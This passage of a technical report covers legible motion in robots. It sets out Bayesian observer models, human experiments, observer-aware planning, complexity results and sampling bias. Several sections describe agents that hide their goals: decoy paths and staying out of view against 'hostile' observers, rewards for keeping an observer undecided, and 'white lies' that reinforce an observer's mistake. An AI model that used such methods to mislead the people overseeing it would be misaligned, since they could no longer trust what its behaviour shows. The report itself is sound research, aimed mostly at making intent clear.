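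| Exaggerated swerve | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 2.74 bits |
| Go straight on | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 4.32 bits |

The swerve is 15 times as likely under A as under B, so it persuades even the observer who expected B. Veering left is only twice as likely under A. But an observer who already knows that the robot is going to A would have given the swerve a probability of only 0.15, against 0.8 for veering left. The most legible move can be far from the most predictable because legibility depends on the ratio of the first two columns, while predictability depends on the first column alone.

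### Scoring and improving a path

Both of Dragan and Srinivasa's scores start from a cost C, which represents what the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. The predictability of a path ξ is

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

so the cheapest path to the goal scores highest. Legibility is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal g_A along the way:

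Legibility(ξ) = Σ_t f(t) × P(g_A | path up to t) / Σ_t f(t)

The original formula uses integrals instead of these sums. The weights f(t) make early moments count more, for example f(t) = T − t for a path of duration T.

Suppose the robot makes three moves with weights 3, 2 and 1. If it veers left three times, a neutral observer's belief in A goes from 0.67 to 0.80 to 0.89, and the path's legibility is 0.75. If the robot swerves on the first move instead, legibility rises to 0.96. Swerving on the last move instead gives only 0.76, although the observer ends up as sure of A as when the swerve comes first.

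To calculate P(g | path), Dragan and Srinivasa apply noisy rationality to whole paths. The probability of seeing the robot take a path from its start S to its present position Q, if its goal is g, is then the share of all paths from S to g that begin this way, with each path weighted by exp(−C). Adding up all possible paths would take too long, so they approximate each sum by its cheapest path. Writing V_g(q) for the cost of the cheapest path from q to g, they get

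P(g | path from S to Q) ∝ P(g) × exp(−C[path] − V_g(Q)) / exp(−V_g(S))

The cost of the path so far is the same whatever the goal, so it cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled. This leaves

P(g | path from S to Q) ∝ P(g) × exp(V_g(S) − V_g(Q))

The simulated observer therefore judges how likely each goal is by how much less effort the robot needs to reach it now than at the start. Effort the robot has wasted on motion that serves none of the goals doesn't affect this judgment.

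To generate a legible path, the program starts with the most efficient path, represented as a list of points. It calculates how moving each point would change the legibility score, shifts the points slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Each step also spreads the changes along the rest of the path, which keeps the motion smooth. If a hand is reaching for the right-hand object of two, its path bulges further to the right over the repetitions. This exaggeration, a classic principle of animation, results from raising the legibility score, without an explicit rule for it.

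The bulge can keep growing without limit. Suppose the cheapest way to finish costs half the squared distance to the goal. With two goals, the observer's odds on A are then

odds on A = prior odds × e^(d × x)

where d is the distance between the goals and x is how far the robot has moved in the direction that leads from B to A. If the goals are one unit apart, one unit of sideways movement multiplies the odds by 2.7, three units by 20 and five by 148. The simulated observer would be surest of A if the robot went off sideways for miles.

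Under the same formula, the robot has to exaggerate more when the goals are closer together, because d is smaller, and when the whole scene is smaller, because halving every distance quarters the exponent. When there are three goals in a row and the robot is heading for the middle one, Dragan and Srinivasa find that the most legible path is also the most predictable, because any bulge would point to a neighbour. If there is an obstacle, their program may bring the arm closer to it than an observer would expect, to make the goal clearer.

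To stop the program from overdoing it, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, added a *trust region*. The program still maximizes legibility, but only among paths with

C[ξ] ≤ c

for some cap c. Once the path reaches the cap, the program adjusts each step so that the cost stays within it. The name reflects the idea that the simulated observer is only believable for paths that a real person would find reasonably normal.

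An observer can use inverse planning to infer an agent's goal from its actions, and an agent that moves legibly chooses its actions to control that inference. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra et al., 2023) calls this *inverse inverse planning* and applies it to animation, with a program that chooses a character's actions for their effect on a simulated audience. A storyteller may want to keep the audience guessing, so the best action isn't always the one that reveals the character's goal soonest.

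### Tests with people

Dragan and Srinivasa's first experiment tested whether people agree with the two scores. They recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot or a hand moving towards one of two objects close together. The hand belonged to either a two-armed robot called HERB or a human whose head was out of the picture. For each of the three movers, the researchers made one path with a higher predictability score and one with a higher legibility score. The differences were modest. HERB's more predictable path scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, while its more legible path scored 0.42 and 0.67.

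One set of participants, who knew the goal, drew the path they expected, then watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. They rated the predictable path 0.8 points higher on average than the legible one (p < 0.001). The researchers report this difference for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. Some people had drawn straight lines for HERB and others curves much like the legible path.

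The other participants didn't know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible path and 5.73 for the predictable one (p = 0.019), while guessing at a random moment would have averaged 2.5. Both effects were small, and the choice of path accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

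To find out what had gone wrong with HERB, the researchers asked five local people how they expected it to reach, and all five imagined something different. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to push against that object as a prop. One cost function cannot describe all of these expectations. Dragan and Srinivasa consider finding the right cost function for each observer a main challenge for the method.

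The second experiment tested the trust region by comparing the dot's most efficient path with six others, whose caps doubled from 10 to 320. Each of the 297 people in the analysis saw one of the seven paths. Every path with a cap of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the most efficient path (p < 0.001). Legibility peaked at a cap of 40, and the cap accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, a much larger effect than in the first experiment.

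The researchers had expected legibility to fall again when the cap was very high, but it didn't fall significantly. They noticed that people who saw the most extreme path had either answered almost at once or waited until the end, so they ran a follow-up with 90 people who saw only the first half of a path. Confidence, which counted negatively when a guess was wrong, was higher with a cap of 40 than with either the most efficient path or the cap of 320 (p = 0.03 across the three conditions). People who saw the extreme path were also more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal (p < 0.001). The case for the trust region is plausible, but it rests largely on a measure the researchers adopted after the first one did not show the expected decline.

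Both experiments used videos, and viewers only had to guess. For *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with three kinds of motion. The legible motion and the predictable motion came from the formulas above, and the *functional* motion came from a standard planner that only has to reach the goal without hitting anything. The researchers measured how quickly people worked out which cup the robot was reaching for, how long the task took and how much people moved while the robot was still moving.

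Legible motion made coordination easiest, followed by predictable motion and then functional motion. Some participants thought the functional motion meant the robot was searching the space or trying to deceive them. The functional planner produces a different path each time, and the researchers chose the least legible path from a small set. This choice exaggerates how much a typical functional path would hinder coordination, but it doesn't affect the comparison between legible and predictable motion.

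The participants also rated whichever motion was easier to work with as the one that had matched their expectations, so they tended to call the legible motion predictable. But in a follow-up where people didn't need to infer the goal, they rated the predictable motion as more predictable. These results are another reason to ask people what they expect beforehand, as the first experiment did.

In some later comparisons, straight motions conveyed a robot's intent better than exaggerated curves. Simple motions can also do as well as motions designed to be legible, depending on how human-like the robot is.

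Experience with a robot could also make the same move both more legible and more predictable. Dragan and Srinivasa found that people got better at predicting a robot's motion after watching it, but how much they improved depended on how natural the motion was. In the running example, suppose the observer has learned that this robot swerves half the time when it is going to A. The swerve is then more legible, because it raises a neutral observer's belief in A to 0.98, and more predictable, because it carries only 1 bit of surprisal for someone who knows the goal.

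### When the observer suspects something else

People who watched the extreme path tended to think the dot was heading for neither goal, but the simulated observer in Dragan and Srinivasa's formula cannot reach that conclusion. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) adds it as a hypothesis. The observer in this paper considers several models of the agent, which can differ in goals, costs or abilities, plus a model M⁰ for the possibility that the agent is following some model the observer hasn't thought of. M⁰ has a low prior and gives every possible behaviour the same small probability, as if the agent acted at random.

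Within this framework, they define three measures, each up to a constant factor:

- *Explicability* is 1 − P(M⁰ | behaviour so far), the probability that one of the observer's own models explains what the agent is doing.
- Legibility is the probability of the true goal given the behaviour so far, added up over all the explicit models that have this goal.
- Predictability is P(rest of the behaviour | behaviour so far).

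Dragan and Srinivasa call a movement predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Sreedharan and colleagues use the term slightly differently, to mean that the observer can foresee the rest of the movement.

Their example is an office robot delivering coffee, watched by a manager who thinks it may be delivering either coffee or mail. A route that is efficient for both errands is explicable but not legible. A route that is efficient only for coffee is both explicable and legible. A third route is inefficient for either errand but leaves the robot only one way to finish, so it is highly predictable. A fourth takes a huge detour that rules out mail delivery. The older formula would give this detour a high legibility score, but an observer who allows for M⁰ may conclude that something is wrong with the robot.

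The running example shows the size of this effect. Suppose each observer gives M⁰ a prior of 5% and divides the rest between A and B as before. The robot now has a fourth option, a wild loop, with probability 0.001 under A and 0.00001 under B. These amounts are subtracted from the probability of going straight on under A and B. M⁰ gives each of the four moves a probability of 0.25.

| First move | Neutral: belief in A | Neutral: belief in M⁰ | Expected B: belief in A | Expected B: belief in M⁰ |
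|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veer left | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Exaggerated swerve | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Wild loop | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Go straight on | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If the observers could consider only A and B, the loop would be the most legible move, at 0.99 for the neutral observer and 0.92 for the one who expected B. When they can also consider M⁰, the loop makes both of them think the robot is doing something else. The swerve still works well on the neutral observer, but the observer who expected B finds a malfunction nearly as likely as A. The safe amount of exaggeration therefore depends on what the observer expected.

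M⁰ serves much the same purpose as the trust region, but without a separate cap. As Sreedharan and colleagues put it, inexplicable plans are also illegible. The probabilities must sum to one, so an observer who gives 0.96 to M⁰ has at most 0.04 left for the true goal. But the designer must still choose M⁰'s prior, which affects the result about as much as the cap would. With a prior of 1%, the observer who expected B would give M⁰ only 0.10 after the swerve.

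Explicability also depends on what else the agent could have done. Two plans may be equally far from the plan the observer considers best, but the one chosen over many good alternatives will seem stranger. A plan can be explicable without the observer settling on a single explanation, so the route that suits both coffee and mail counts as explicable.

An explicable agent may have to hide its goal. In the table, going straight on is the least suspicious move to an observer who expected B, and it makes that observer surer of B. Sreedharan and colleagues call such behaviour a white lie when the agent's real model isn't among those the observer considers. A planner that only tries to avoid surprising people could therefore reinforce their mistakes.

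Sreedharan and colleagues show that earlier definitions are special cases of theirs. For example, their legibility reduces to the older form when the prior of M⁰ is zero, and their explicability reduces to the older forms when the observer has a single explicit model. The paper contains no experiments with people. It considers only single encounters and assumes that the observer doesn't expect the agent to adapt its behaviour to the observer's beliefs. An observer who knew that the robot was trying to be legible might forgive a swerve, but modelling this would need another level of beliefs about beliefs.

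### Legible plans and adjustable expressiveness

The same ideas apply to plans made of separate actions, such as fetching a cup and then filling it. Persiani and Hellström use standard planning software to produce legible plans. To judge how well some observed actions fit a goal, their simulated observer compares two costs:

R = cost of the best plan for the goal / cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions

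R is 1 if the actions lie on an efficient plan for a goal and falls towards 0 as they become more wasteful. The probability of the actions under each goal is proportional to e^(R/τ), and a smaller τ makes the observer more sensitive to waste. The robot generates up to 200 different plans for its real goal and translates each into the observer's model of the robot. It then picks the plan with the highest value of legibility minus γ times the plan's length.

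In their example, a scout robot searches a building while a commander follows it on a map. The robot chooses a more difficult route over some obstacles because it leads away from the other rooms on the commander's map. The map doesn't show the obstacles, so the commander may not realize how difficult the detour is.

Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine standard planning problems. With 200 plans to choose from and γ = 0, the chosen plans were on average 1.54 times as legible as the optimal plan but 2.09 times as long. With γ = 0.01, they were 1.16 times as legible and 1.36 times as long, and with γ = 0.1 they hardly differed from the optimal plan. In a block-stacking problem, legible plans could be six times the optimal length because repeating some actions in a loop kept raising the score, which is the same tendency to exaggerate as with the robot arm.

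They also simulated observers who missed parts of the plan. In a delivery problem, the gain in legibility dropped from a factor of 3.08 for an observer who saw everything to 1.15 for one who missed 80% of the details. In an intrusion-detection problem, it rose from 1.00 to 1.16. The effect of inattention is therefore hard to predict. The tests involved no human observers, so they don't show whether people would find these plans clearer.

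A robot may not always want to be as legible as possible. It might prefer a direct path when nobody is around, or a moderate curve when time is short. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* lets the user choose a setting from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). It scores each position x on the path by

φ(x) = −log P(g_A | x)

which is the surprisal of the true goal for an observer who sees the robot at x. The probability comes from assuming that a robot with goal g is most likely to be near g, with the chance falling off as a bell curve. The program generates many curved paths, adds up the surprisal along each with more weight on early points, and ranks the totals. One network then learns to draw a path with a requested rank, and a second turns the path into robot movements.

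In simulated reaching tasks, the program always reached the goal, and at its most legible setting it scored about as well as the earlier Legibility Diffuser. On a measure of distance from the wrong goal in a three-dimensional task, the program scored 3.88 and Legibility Diffuser 3.85, compared with 3.05 for a similar network that ignored legibility. Legibility also rose steadily with the setting. However, the bell-curve observer uses only the robot's current position, not its starting point or speed. The settings are ranks, so 0 refers to the middle of the training paths, which isn't necessarily the most efficient path, although the paper calls it the most predictable. The paper leaves tests with people to future work.

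### Several observers, and hiding the goal

A legible path helps only if the observer can see the revealing part, and a robot may also have some observers it wants to inform and others it wants to keep guessing. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* gives each observer a region they can see and a *motive* between −1 and 1. The robot should be legible to those with positive motives and illegible to the rest, where

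illegibility = 1 − legibility

and both scores consider only the part of the path that the observer sees. Its planner, DUBIOUS, has two ways to deal with a hostile observer. It can head for a decoy goal and turn off late, or it can stay out of sight as far as possible.

In one simulated scene, a single friendly observer can see only part of the area. A straight path has a legibility of 0.440 for this observer. The path that would be most legible to someone who could see everything scores 0.333, because its exaggerated curve leaves the observer's view. DUBIOUS scores slightly higher than the straight path, at 0.452, because its path stays in view for longer, although this takes it closer to the wrong goals.

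In another scene, a friendly and a hostile observer have overlapping views. The straight path has a legibility of 0.438 for both. The decoy strategy raises this to 0.539 for the friendly observer and lowers it to 0.294 for the hostile one. If the robot avoids the hostile observer's view altogether, the scores are 0.540 and 0. The zero is a convention for an observer who sees nothing, but a real observer would still have a prior and might guess the goal correctly.

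When one observer's view lies entirely inside the other's, the robot cannot satisfy both. In the scene with a friendly observer (motive 1) and a mildly hostile one (motive −0.25), the planner tried to mislead the hostile observer, which lowered the friendly observer's score from 0.431 on the straight path to 0.390. The planner's paths also became more extreme the longer it ran, so its designers had to tune its settings and fix the number of steps.

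The method assumes that the robot knows where each observer is looking and which observers are friendly and which are hostile, and that none of this changes. Its simulated observers also never learn, whereas real observers would probably start to recognize a decoy if the robot used the same one every time. Friendly and hostile observers might talk to each other, in which case revealing the goal to one would reveal it to both.

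### What feedback would add

Nearly all of these methods are open-loop, so the robot must decide in advance how much to exaggerate. In the running example, an ordinary veer to the left is too little for an observer who expected B. A robot that always swerved would make its goal clearer to this observer but needlessly surprise observers who already knew where it was going.

With feedback, the robot could start with the ordinary move and exaggerate only if necessary. If the observer says "it is going to B" after the first veer, a second veer would raise the robot's mean estimate of the observer's belief in A to only 0.45, while a swerve would raise it to 0.83.

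Feedback could also help the robot learn the observer's cost function. The five people who imagined HERB reaching in five different ways would each need a different legible path. A robot could ask them to draw the path they expect and give more weight to cost functions that make the drawing likely, much as the particle filter does with reward weights. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning the cost function from people's demonstrations, but note that this is difficult for arms with many joints.

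The robot could also learn how much exaggeration the observer tolerates. Dragan and Srinivasa propose adapting the cap to the user. A robot could lower it for someone who looks confused after a swerve or says that it seems to be heading for neither goal. In Sreedharan and colleagues' terms, this person has shifted some belief to M⁰. The robot would still have to find out what they now think it is doing, because M⁰ represents only that they have stopped believing the explanations on the list. They may think it is broken, clumsy, or on an errand they hadn't considered, and each calls for a different response.

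A reach for a cup may be over before the robot can detect and interpret the observer's reaction. If so, the robot has to plan that reach open-loop and use what it learns for the next one. This would work better in the tea-making task, where the same person watches several reaches in a row, than in a corridor where the robot passes each person once.

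## The computing cost of nested inference

If a robot learns from one reach for a cup before planning the next, it has to finish its calculations in the pause between them. The running example takes almost no time to compute because it has only two goals, two types of observer and three or four moves. Computing time rises quickly with more goals, observer types or moves. The robot has to make a plan for each goal it could have, use those plans to simulate the observer's inference, and then infer which type of observer it is dealing with.

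### Where the cost arises

The innermost calculation is planning. The noisily rational formula needs a Q value for every action in every state, and a planner has to compute these values separately for each goal.

The response rule can require more planning, because people choose actions according to how worthwhile they are. Brooks and Szafir's program needed a value for each step the walker could take, given the strategy the walker expected from the robot. With four strategies and three possible destinations for the walker, it needed 12 sets of values.

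Suppose a robot has five possible goals and three possible skill levels, so the observer considers 15 hypotheses. If skill changes only β, five sets of Q values are enough, because β affects only how the formula turns them into probabilities. If each of 20 observer types has a different idea of what the robot tries to avoid, the planner needs 100 sets. It can compute these in advance as long as the surroundings stay the same.

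Listing every belief the observer might hold is much harder, even if probabilities are restricted to multiples of 0.1. Each belief then divides ten tenths among the hypotheses, so n hypotheses allow (n + 9)! / (10! × (n − 1)!) possible beliefs.

| What the observer is unsure about | Hypotheses | Possible beliefs in steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two goals | 2 | 11 |
| Five goals | 5 | 1,001 |
| Five goals and three levels of skill | 15 | 1,961,256 |

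Halving the step to 0.05 raises the last figure to about 1.4 billion. But 20 observer types that each carry one belief over the 15 hypotheses need only 300 numbers, plus 20 weights, and updating them after a move takes a few hundred multiplications. Tracking a second-order belief therefore takes little computation once the plans are ready, provided the list of types is short.

Choosing actions for their effect on the observer takes more computation than ordinary planning. A robot with five possible moves can make 9,765,625 different sequences of ten moves. An ordinary planner doesn't have to consider most of them separately, because it treats all sequences that lead to the same place as equivalent from then on. A robot planning to make its goal clear to the observer can't do this, because two routes to the same doorway may leave the observer with different beliefs.

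### A simpler planning problem

The interactive POMDP, in which agents can model one another to any finite depth, covers all of this in principle. *A unifying framework for observer-aware planning and its complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) cites an estimate that the computation needed to solve finitely nested versions is doubly exponential in the size of the problem. An amount that grew as 2^(2^n) would rise from 256 at n = 3 to about 4.3 billion at n = 5.

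They propose a less general model, the *observer-aware Markov decision process*, written as ⟨S, A, T, γ, ι, Θ, B, R⟩:

- S and A are the possible states and actions, and T gives the probability of each next state.
- γ is the discount on later rewards, and ι is the starting state.
- Θ is the set of hypotheses about the agent, such as its possible goals or abilities.
- B gives the belief that the agent assumes the observer holds after any history of states and actions.
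- R is the agent's reward, which can depend on the state, the action and the observer's belief.

The choice of reward function R determines the kind of behaviour the agent plans. R can reward the agent for making the observer confident of its true goal, which produces legible behaviour, or for keeping the observer undecided, which hides the goal. In one example, a robot stacks lettered blocks to spell either "ARMS" or "RAMS". The most efficient first move suits both words. A legible robot instead puts the R on the A, which makes "RAMS" take more work to spell. A robot rewarded for seeming capable might pick up an oddly shaped block and put it down again to show that it can.

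The model follows from the interactive POMDP under five assumptions. The observer only watches. The agent knows how the observer interprets what it does. The observer sees every state and action, and the agent sees every state. The agent's reward takes the form of R above. Miura and Zilberstein prove that the agent then always knows what the observer believes, because it can calculate the belief from the history.

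In this report's notation, μ puts all its weight on a single belief. The model is open-loop, with one observer type and no correction step. Much of the reduction in computation therefore comes from leaving out second-order uncertainty. A planner that also had to consider 20 observer types and their responses would lose much of that reduction.

Miura and Zilberstein prove that even the simpler problem, deciding whether any plan can reach a given score within a limited number of steps when the observer uses Bayes' rule, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows an efficient method for solving them. The problem is still NP-hard when actions always have their intended effects and the agent must choose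 each action from its current state alone, so an efficient general method is unlikely in that case too.

The proof turns a logical puzzle into a planning problem, and the difficulty comes from the observer's belief, which records every choice so far. Recording the choices takes one hypothesis for each variable in the puzzle, so the proof doesn't show that planning is hard when the observer considers only two or three goals.

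Van Rooij and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about intentional communication, in which a sender chooses actions to convey a meaning and a receiver infers that meaning. They found both tasks intractable in general but manageable in some restricted situations. People communicate this way routinely, so they presumably rely on such restrictions or accept approximate answers.

### What the planners can solve

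Miura and Zilberstein tested two search methods, AO* and UCT, on mazes, blocks and a car approaching a crosswalk. AO* always finds the best plan if it finishes. UCT simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the actions that have gone well so far. It can stop at any time and return a plan, but that plan may not be the best.

The car has 31 positions along its path and 5 speeds, and the pedestrian has 11 positions, which makes 1,705 states, a small number for an ordinary planner. But at each step the car can choose among up to five changes of speed and the pedestrian either moves or doesn't, so ten steps allow up to ten billion histories. AO* exceeded its limits of 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory when the car was trying to show that it had noticed the pedestrian. It also failed on a maze that required legible motion, although it did better with the blocks.

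UCT improved on the ordinary efficient plan in every problem except one, where the efficient plan was already the best. The reported times exclude the time spent calculating Q values for every state, action and hypothesis, so the total computing time is higher.

In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024), the agent can also send messages. One example is a robot that sorts rubbish. When it puts a bottle in the wrong bin, the observer can't tell whether it slipped or doesn't know where bottles go. The robot can accept a penalty to state which bin it is aiming for, which lets the observer distinguish its intention from its skill.

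The observer model treats messages as evidence that may be wrong. In a maze where each goal has a colour and a shape, a robot going to a green square says "green" with probability 0.2 and "blue" with probability 0.05. The message "green" therefore multiplies the odds of a green goal against a blue one of the same shape by four, the same effect as two left veers in the running example. The robot can also use its moves to rule out some goals, then send the message that distinguishes the remaining ones.

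Messages enlarge the search, since nine moves and five messages (including silence) give the robot 45 combinations to try in each situation. A false message is usually a bad idea whatever the move, but basic UCT still has to try it with all nine. The researchers therefore split the decision so that the program picks a message first and a move second, or the reverse. Once a message has done badly, the program rarely tries it again.

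The tests used 60 random mazes and 30 sorting problems, with 10,000 simulated futures before every step. Splitting helped most on the sorting problems and rarely made results worse. The extended problem is also PSPACE-complete.

### When the observer sees only part of the behaviour

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) drops the assumption that the observer sees everything, so the observer has to infer where the agent is as well as what it wants. The agent still knows exactly what the observer has seen, so it can calculate the observer's belief.

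This version of the model also handles hypotheses that change over time, so it needs far fewer of them to represent predictability. Miura and Zilberstein's version would need a separate hypothesis for every path the agent might take, which could mean about 1.1 trillion hypotheses with four possible moves at each of 20 steps. Lepers and colleagues have the observer predict only the next move, so there are four hypotheses at each step.

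Their planner adapts a method called heuristic search value iteration. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best score the agent could achieve, and explores the futures where the two differ most. In the experiments, it stopped when the gap at the starting point fell to 0.001, or after an hour. Planners for ordinary POMDPs can use bounds computed for one belief to bound the values of others. Here the value can change abruptly from one belief to the next, so the planner has to store separate bounds for each belief. In the predictability problems, for example, the observer predicts whichever move seems most likely, and the reward changes abruptly when a different move becomes the most likely.

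The problems were small. Lepers and colleagues show one seven-by-seven maze with three possible goals, so there are at most 147 combinations of position and goal. Even if probabilities are limited to steps of 0.1, an observer could hold about 1.75 quadrillion different beliefs over these combinations. The search is feasible only because the robot's moves can produce very few of these beliefs.

The program closed the gap much faster for predictability than for legibility or explicability. Lepers and colleagues suggest that the predictability maze was easier because it had fewer open spaces, and that its rewards may have guided the search better. Starting from tighter bounds generally helped, especially with the harder problems.

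The table compares the plans that required the extra computation with those of an agent that takes the best route and ignores the observer. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Task | Ignores the observer | Plans for the observer | Reduction in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, goal on the left | −4.12 | −3.59 | 13% |
| Legibility, goal in the middle | −3.56 | −3.10 | 13% |
| Legibility, observer sees half the visible moves | −3.26 | −3.02 | 7% |
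| Explicability | −1.51 | −1.05 | 30% |
| Predictable next move | −3.41 | −1.61 | 53% |
| Predictable next position | −8.40 | −2.46 | 71% |

The tasks use different rewards, so the percentages are only a rough guide. But legibility, one of the harder tasks to solve, showed the smallest gain over the ordinary route. The scores also come from the same simulated observer that the planner was trying to satisfy. In the best plan for two of the legibility problems, the robot returned to a visible cell several times to make its goal clearer, and a real person might well think it was malfunctioning. None of these planning papers tested its observer model on people.

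One way to reduce the search is to divide the observer's possible beliefs into a regular grid. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) presents two such methods, both with theoretical guarantees. Grid-VI works through the whole grid, while Grid-RTDP concentrates on promising states. When stopped early, Grid-RTDP did about as well as an existing method that has no guarantees.

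With 100 positions and five goals, a grid in steps of 0.1 has about 100,000 combinations of position and belief, which is manageable, but with 15 hypotheses it has 196 million. A coarse grid can also lose weak evidence. If a program rounded each new belief to the nearest tenth, a move that raised a belief from 0.30 to 0.34 would have no effect, however often the robot repeated it.

### Why sampling can give the wrong answer

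When there are too many possibilities to add up, a program can draw random samples and average them, which is called a *Monte Carlo* estimate. A second-order model may need one such estimate inside another. For example, the program may draw random observers and, for each one, draw random goals to estimate how surprised that observer would be.

The robot's sharp turn had a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, so it carried 2.03 bits of surprisal for the observer who was 18% sure of A. A program can estimate this surprisal by drawing a few goals from the observer's belief, averaging the turn's probability over them, and taking the logarithm. The table shows the long-run average of this estimate.

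| Goals drawn for each estimate | Average estimated surprisal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 bits |
| 2 | 2.53 bits |
| 10 | 2.15 bits |
| 100 | 2.04 bits |
| Exact calculation | 2.03 bits |

Averaging a million repetitions of the one-sample estimate gives a very precise but wrong answer of 2.75 bits. The average of a logarithm generally differs from the logarithm of the average, so errors in the inner estimate don't cancel out. The same bias arises when the program divides by an estimated total, as Bayes' rule requires, or puts an estimated Q value into the exponential formula. An outer step that only averages the inner estimates would not cause this bias.

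*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) bounds the error when the program draws N outer samples and M inner samples for each, or T = N × M inner samples in total. For most calculations, both N and M have to grow for the error to approach zero. If they grow in proportion, the bound on the mean squared error falls as 1/√T. If the outer calculation is smooth enough (continuously differentiable), N can grow as the square of M, and the bound falls faster, as 1/T^(2/3). For an ordinary average of T samples, without nesting, the mean squared error falls as 1/T.

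To make the typical error ten times smaller, a program therefore needs about 100 times as many samples for an ordinary average, 1,000 times as many for a smooth nested one, and 10,000 times as many for the more general case. These figures come from upper bounds on the error, so some problems will need fewer samples. But *On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* (2016) reports a test on a simple model that also takes a logarithm, in which the error shrank at the predicted rate. More levels slow convergence further. If a second inner level behaves like the first, the mean squared error shrinks only as 1/√T, even in the smooth case.

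A program also has to set the number of inner samples before its running time is known. *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (2018) proposes starting with few and increasing the number during the run. The estimate still converges if the number of inner samples grows without limit. The bias is larger than in the standard method because the average includes the rough early estimates. It is about twice as large if the standard method's bias falls with the square root of the number of outer samples.

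None of this affects the running example, which has only two goals, so a program can sum over them exactly. Sampling the observer types but summing over each type's goals would also avoid the inner error. Nested sampling becomes necessary when there are too many inner possibilities to sum over, as there may be with continuous reward weights or long paths.

### What each shortcut gives up

The simplest way to save computing time is to consider only a few observer types. The robot then has less planning and fewer updates to do, and it can often compute sums exactly. But it will misread an observer who fits none of those types.

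An agent can also track the observer's belief without planning how to change it, as Callaghan and colleagues' card-sorting learner does. Such an agent can notice that someone expects it to go to B and say "I'm going to A", but it can't work out that a detour now would make a later message clearer. In a corridor, that loss may be small because a few words are usually enough to make the agent's destination clear.

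Designers can run much of the computation before the interaction begins, as Lee, Simmons and Admoni did for their particle filter. This works for a known set of tasks, but a new obstacle can make the stored plans wrong. A neural network can learn to approximate the answers in new situations, but it needs many training examples, and its designers have to test how accurate it is outside them.

Probabilistic programming languages let a designer write one inference inside another, which is called *nested conditioning*, and then carry out the calculation. This makes a model easier to write and change, but the computer still has to do the nested calculations. If the language uses nested sampling, the program's results can have the bias described above. The memo language, designed for models of people reasoning about one another, instead sums over every combination of the values the designer lists.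 It turns the model into array operations that run quickly on graphics processors, but the designer has to keep the lists short because every new variable multiplies the number of combinations.

Language models can also help decide what to put on the lists. AutoToM uses a language model to propose mental states that might explain someone's behaviour and to estimate the probabilities that inverse planning needs. If the result is too uncertain, AutoToM revises its model of the person, for instance by adding a variable. Like the 2026 program for human–robot building under hidden goals, AutoToM saves the designer from writing a planner for every hypothesis, and it may propose a hypothesis that nobody had listed. But the probabilities now come from a language model, so they may be inconsistent from one question to the next or fail to match what people do.

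| Shortcut | What it saves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Few observer types | Planning and updates for each extra type | Observers unlike any type on the list |
| Tracking without planning | The search through future beliefs | Actions that pay off only several steps later |
| A grid of beliefs | Separate treatment of nearly identical beliefs | Precision, especially where values jump |
| Plans computed in advance | Time during the encounter | Flexibility when the surroundings change |
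| A learned network | Repeated planning and inference | Reliability outside the training examples |
| Nested sampling | Sums over long lists | Accuracy, unless the inner samples also grow |
| Hypotheses from a language model | Hand-written lists and planners | Assurance that the probabilities are consistent |

Designers can combine these methods. A robot in a familiar building might compute its plans overnight, track 20 observer types during the day, and use a language model to generate new hypotheses only when a person's reactions fit none of the types.

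### When another level of recursion pays

The models so far stop at the same depth. In the 2024 paper, a level-2 robot plans for a level-1 observer, who assumes it is a level-0 robot, which ignores observers. A level-3 observer would know that the robot is choosing its moves for their effect on observers.

Each extra level of nesting multiplies the computation. If each of the 20 observer types considered 20 ways the robot might picture the observer, the robot would have to track 400 combinations. With 15 hypotheses in each, it would track 6,000 numbers instead of 300, and another level of the same kind would raise that to 120,000.

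The running example shows what such a level would change. Suppose a robot trying to show its goal chooses each move with a probability proportional to how strongly a neutral level-1 observer would believe in that goal after seeing the move. A robot trying to hide its goal uses the observer's belief in the wrong goal instead. For simplicity, the extra effort of a swerve doesn't affect either robot's choice. The table gives a neutral observer's belief in A after each move.

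| First move | Observer thinks the robot ignores them | Observer thinks it is showing its goal | Observer thinks it is hiding its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veer left | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Exaggerated swerve | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Go straight on | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

If the observer trusts the robot to be helpful, the extra level changes the observer's belief by at most 0.06. Getting the observer's prior wrong matters far more. After a left veer, a neutral observer's belief is 0.67, while the belief of an observer who expected B is 0.18. A helpful robot with spare computing time would usually gain more from considering another prior than from adding another level.

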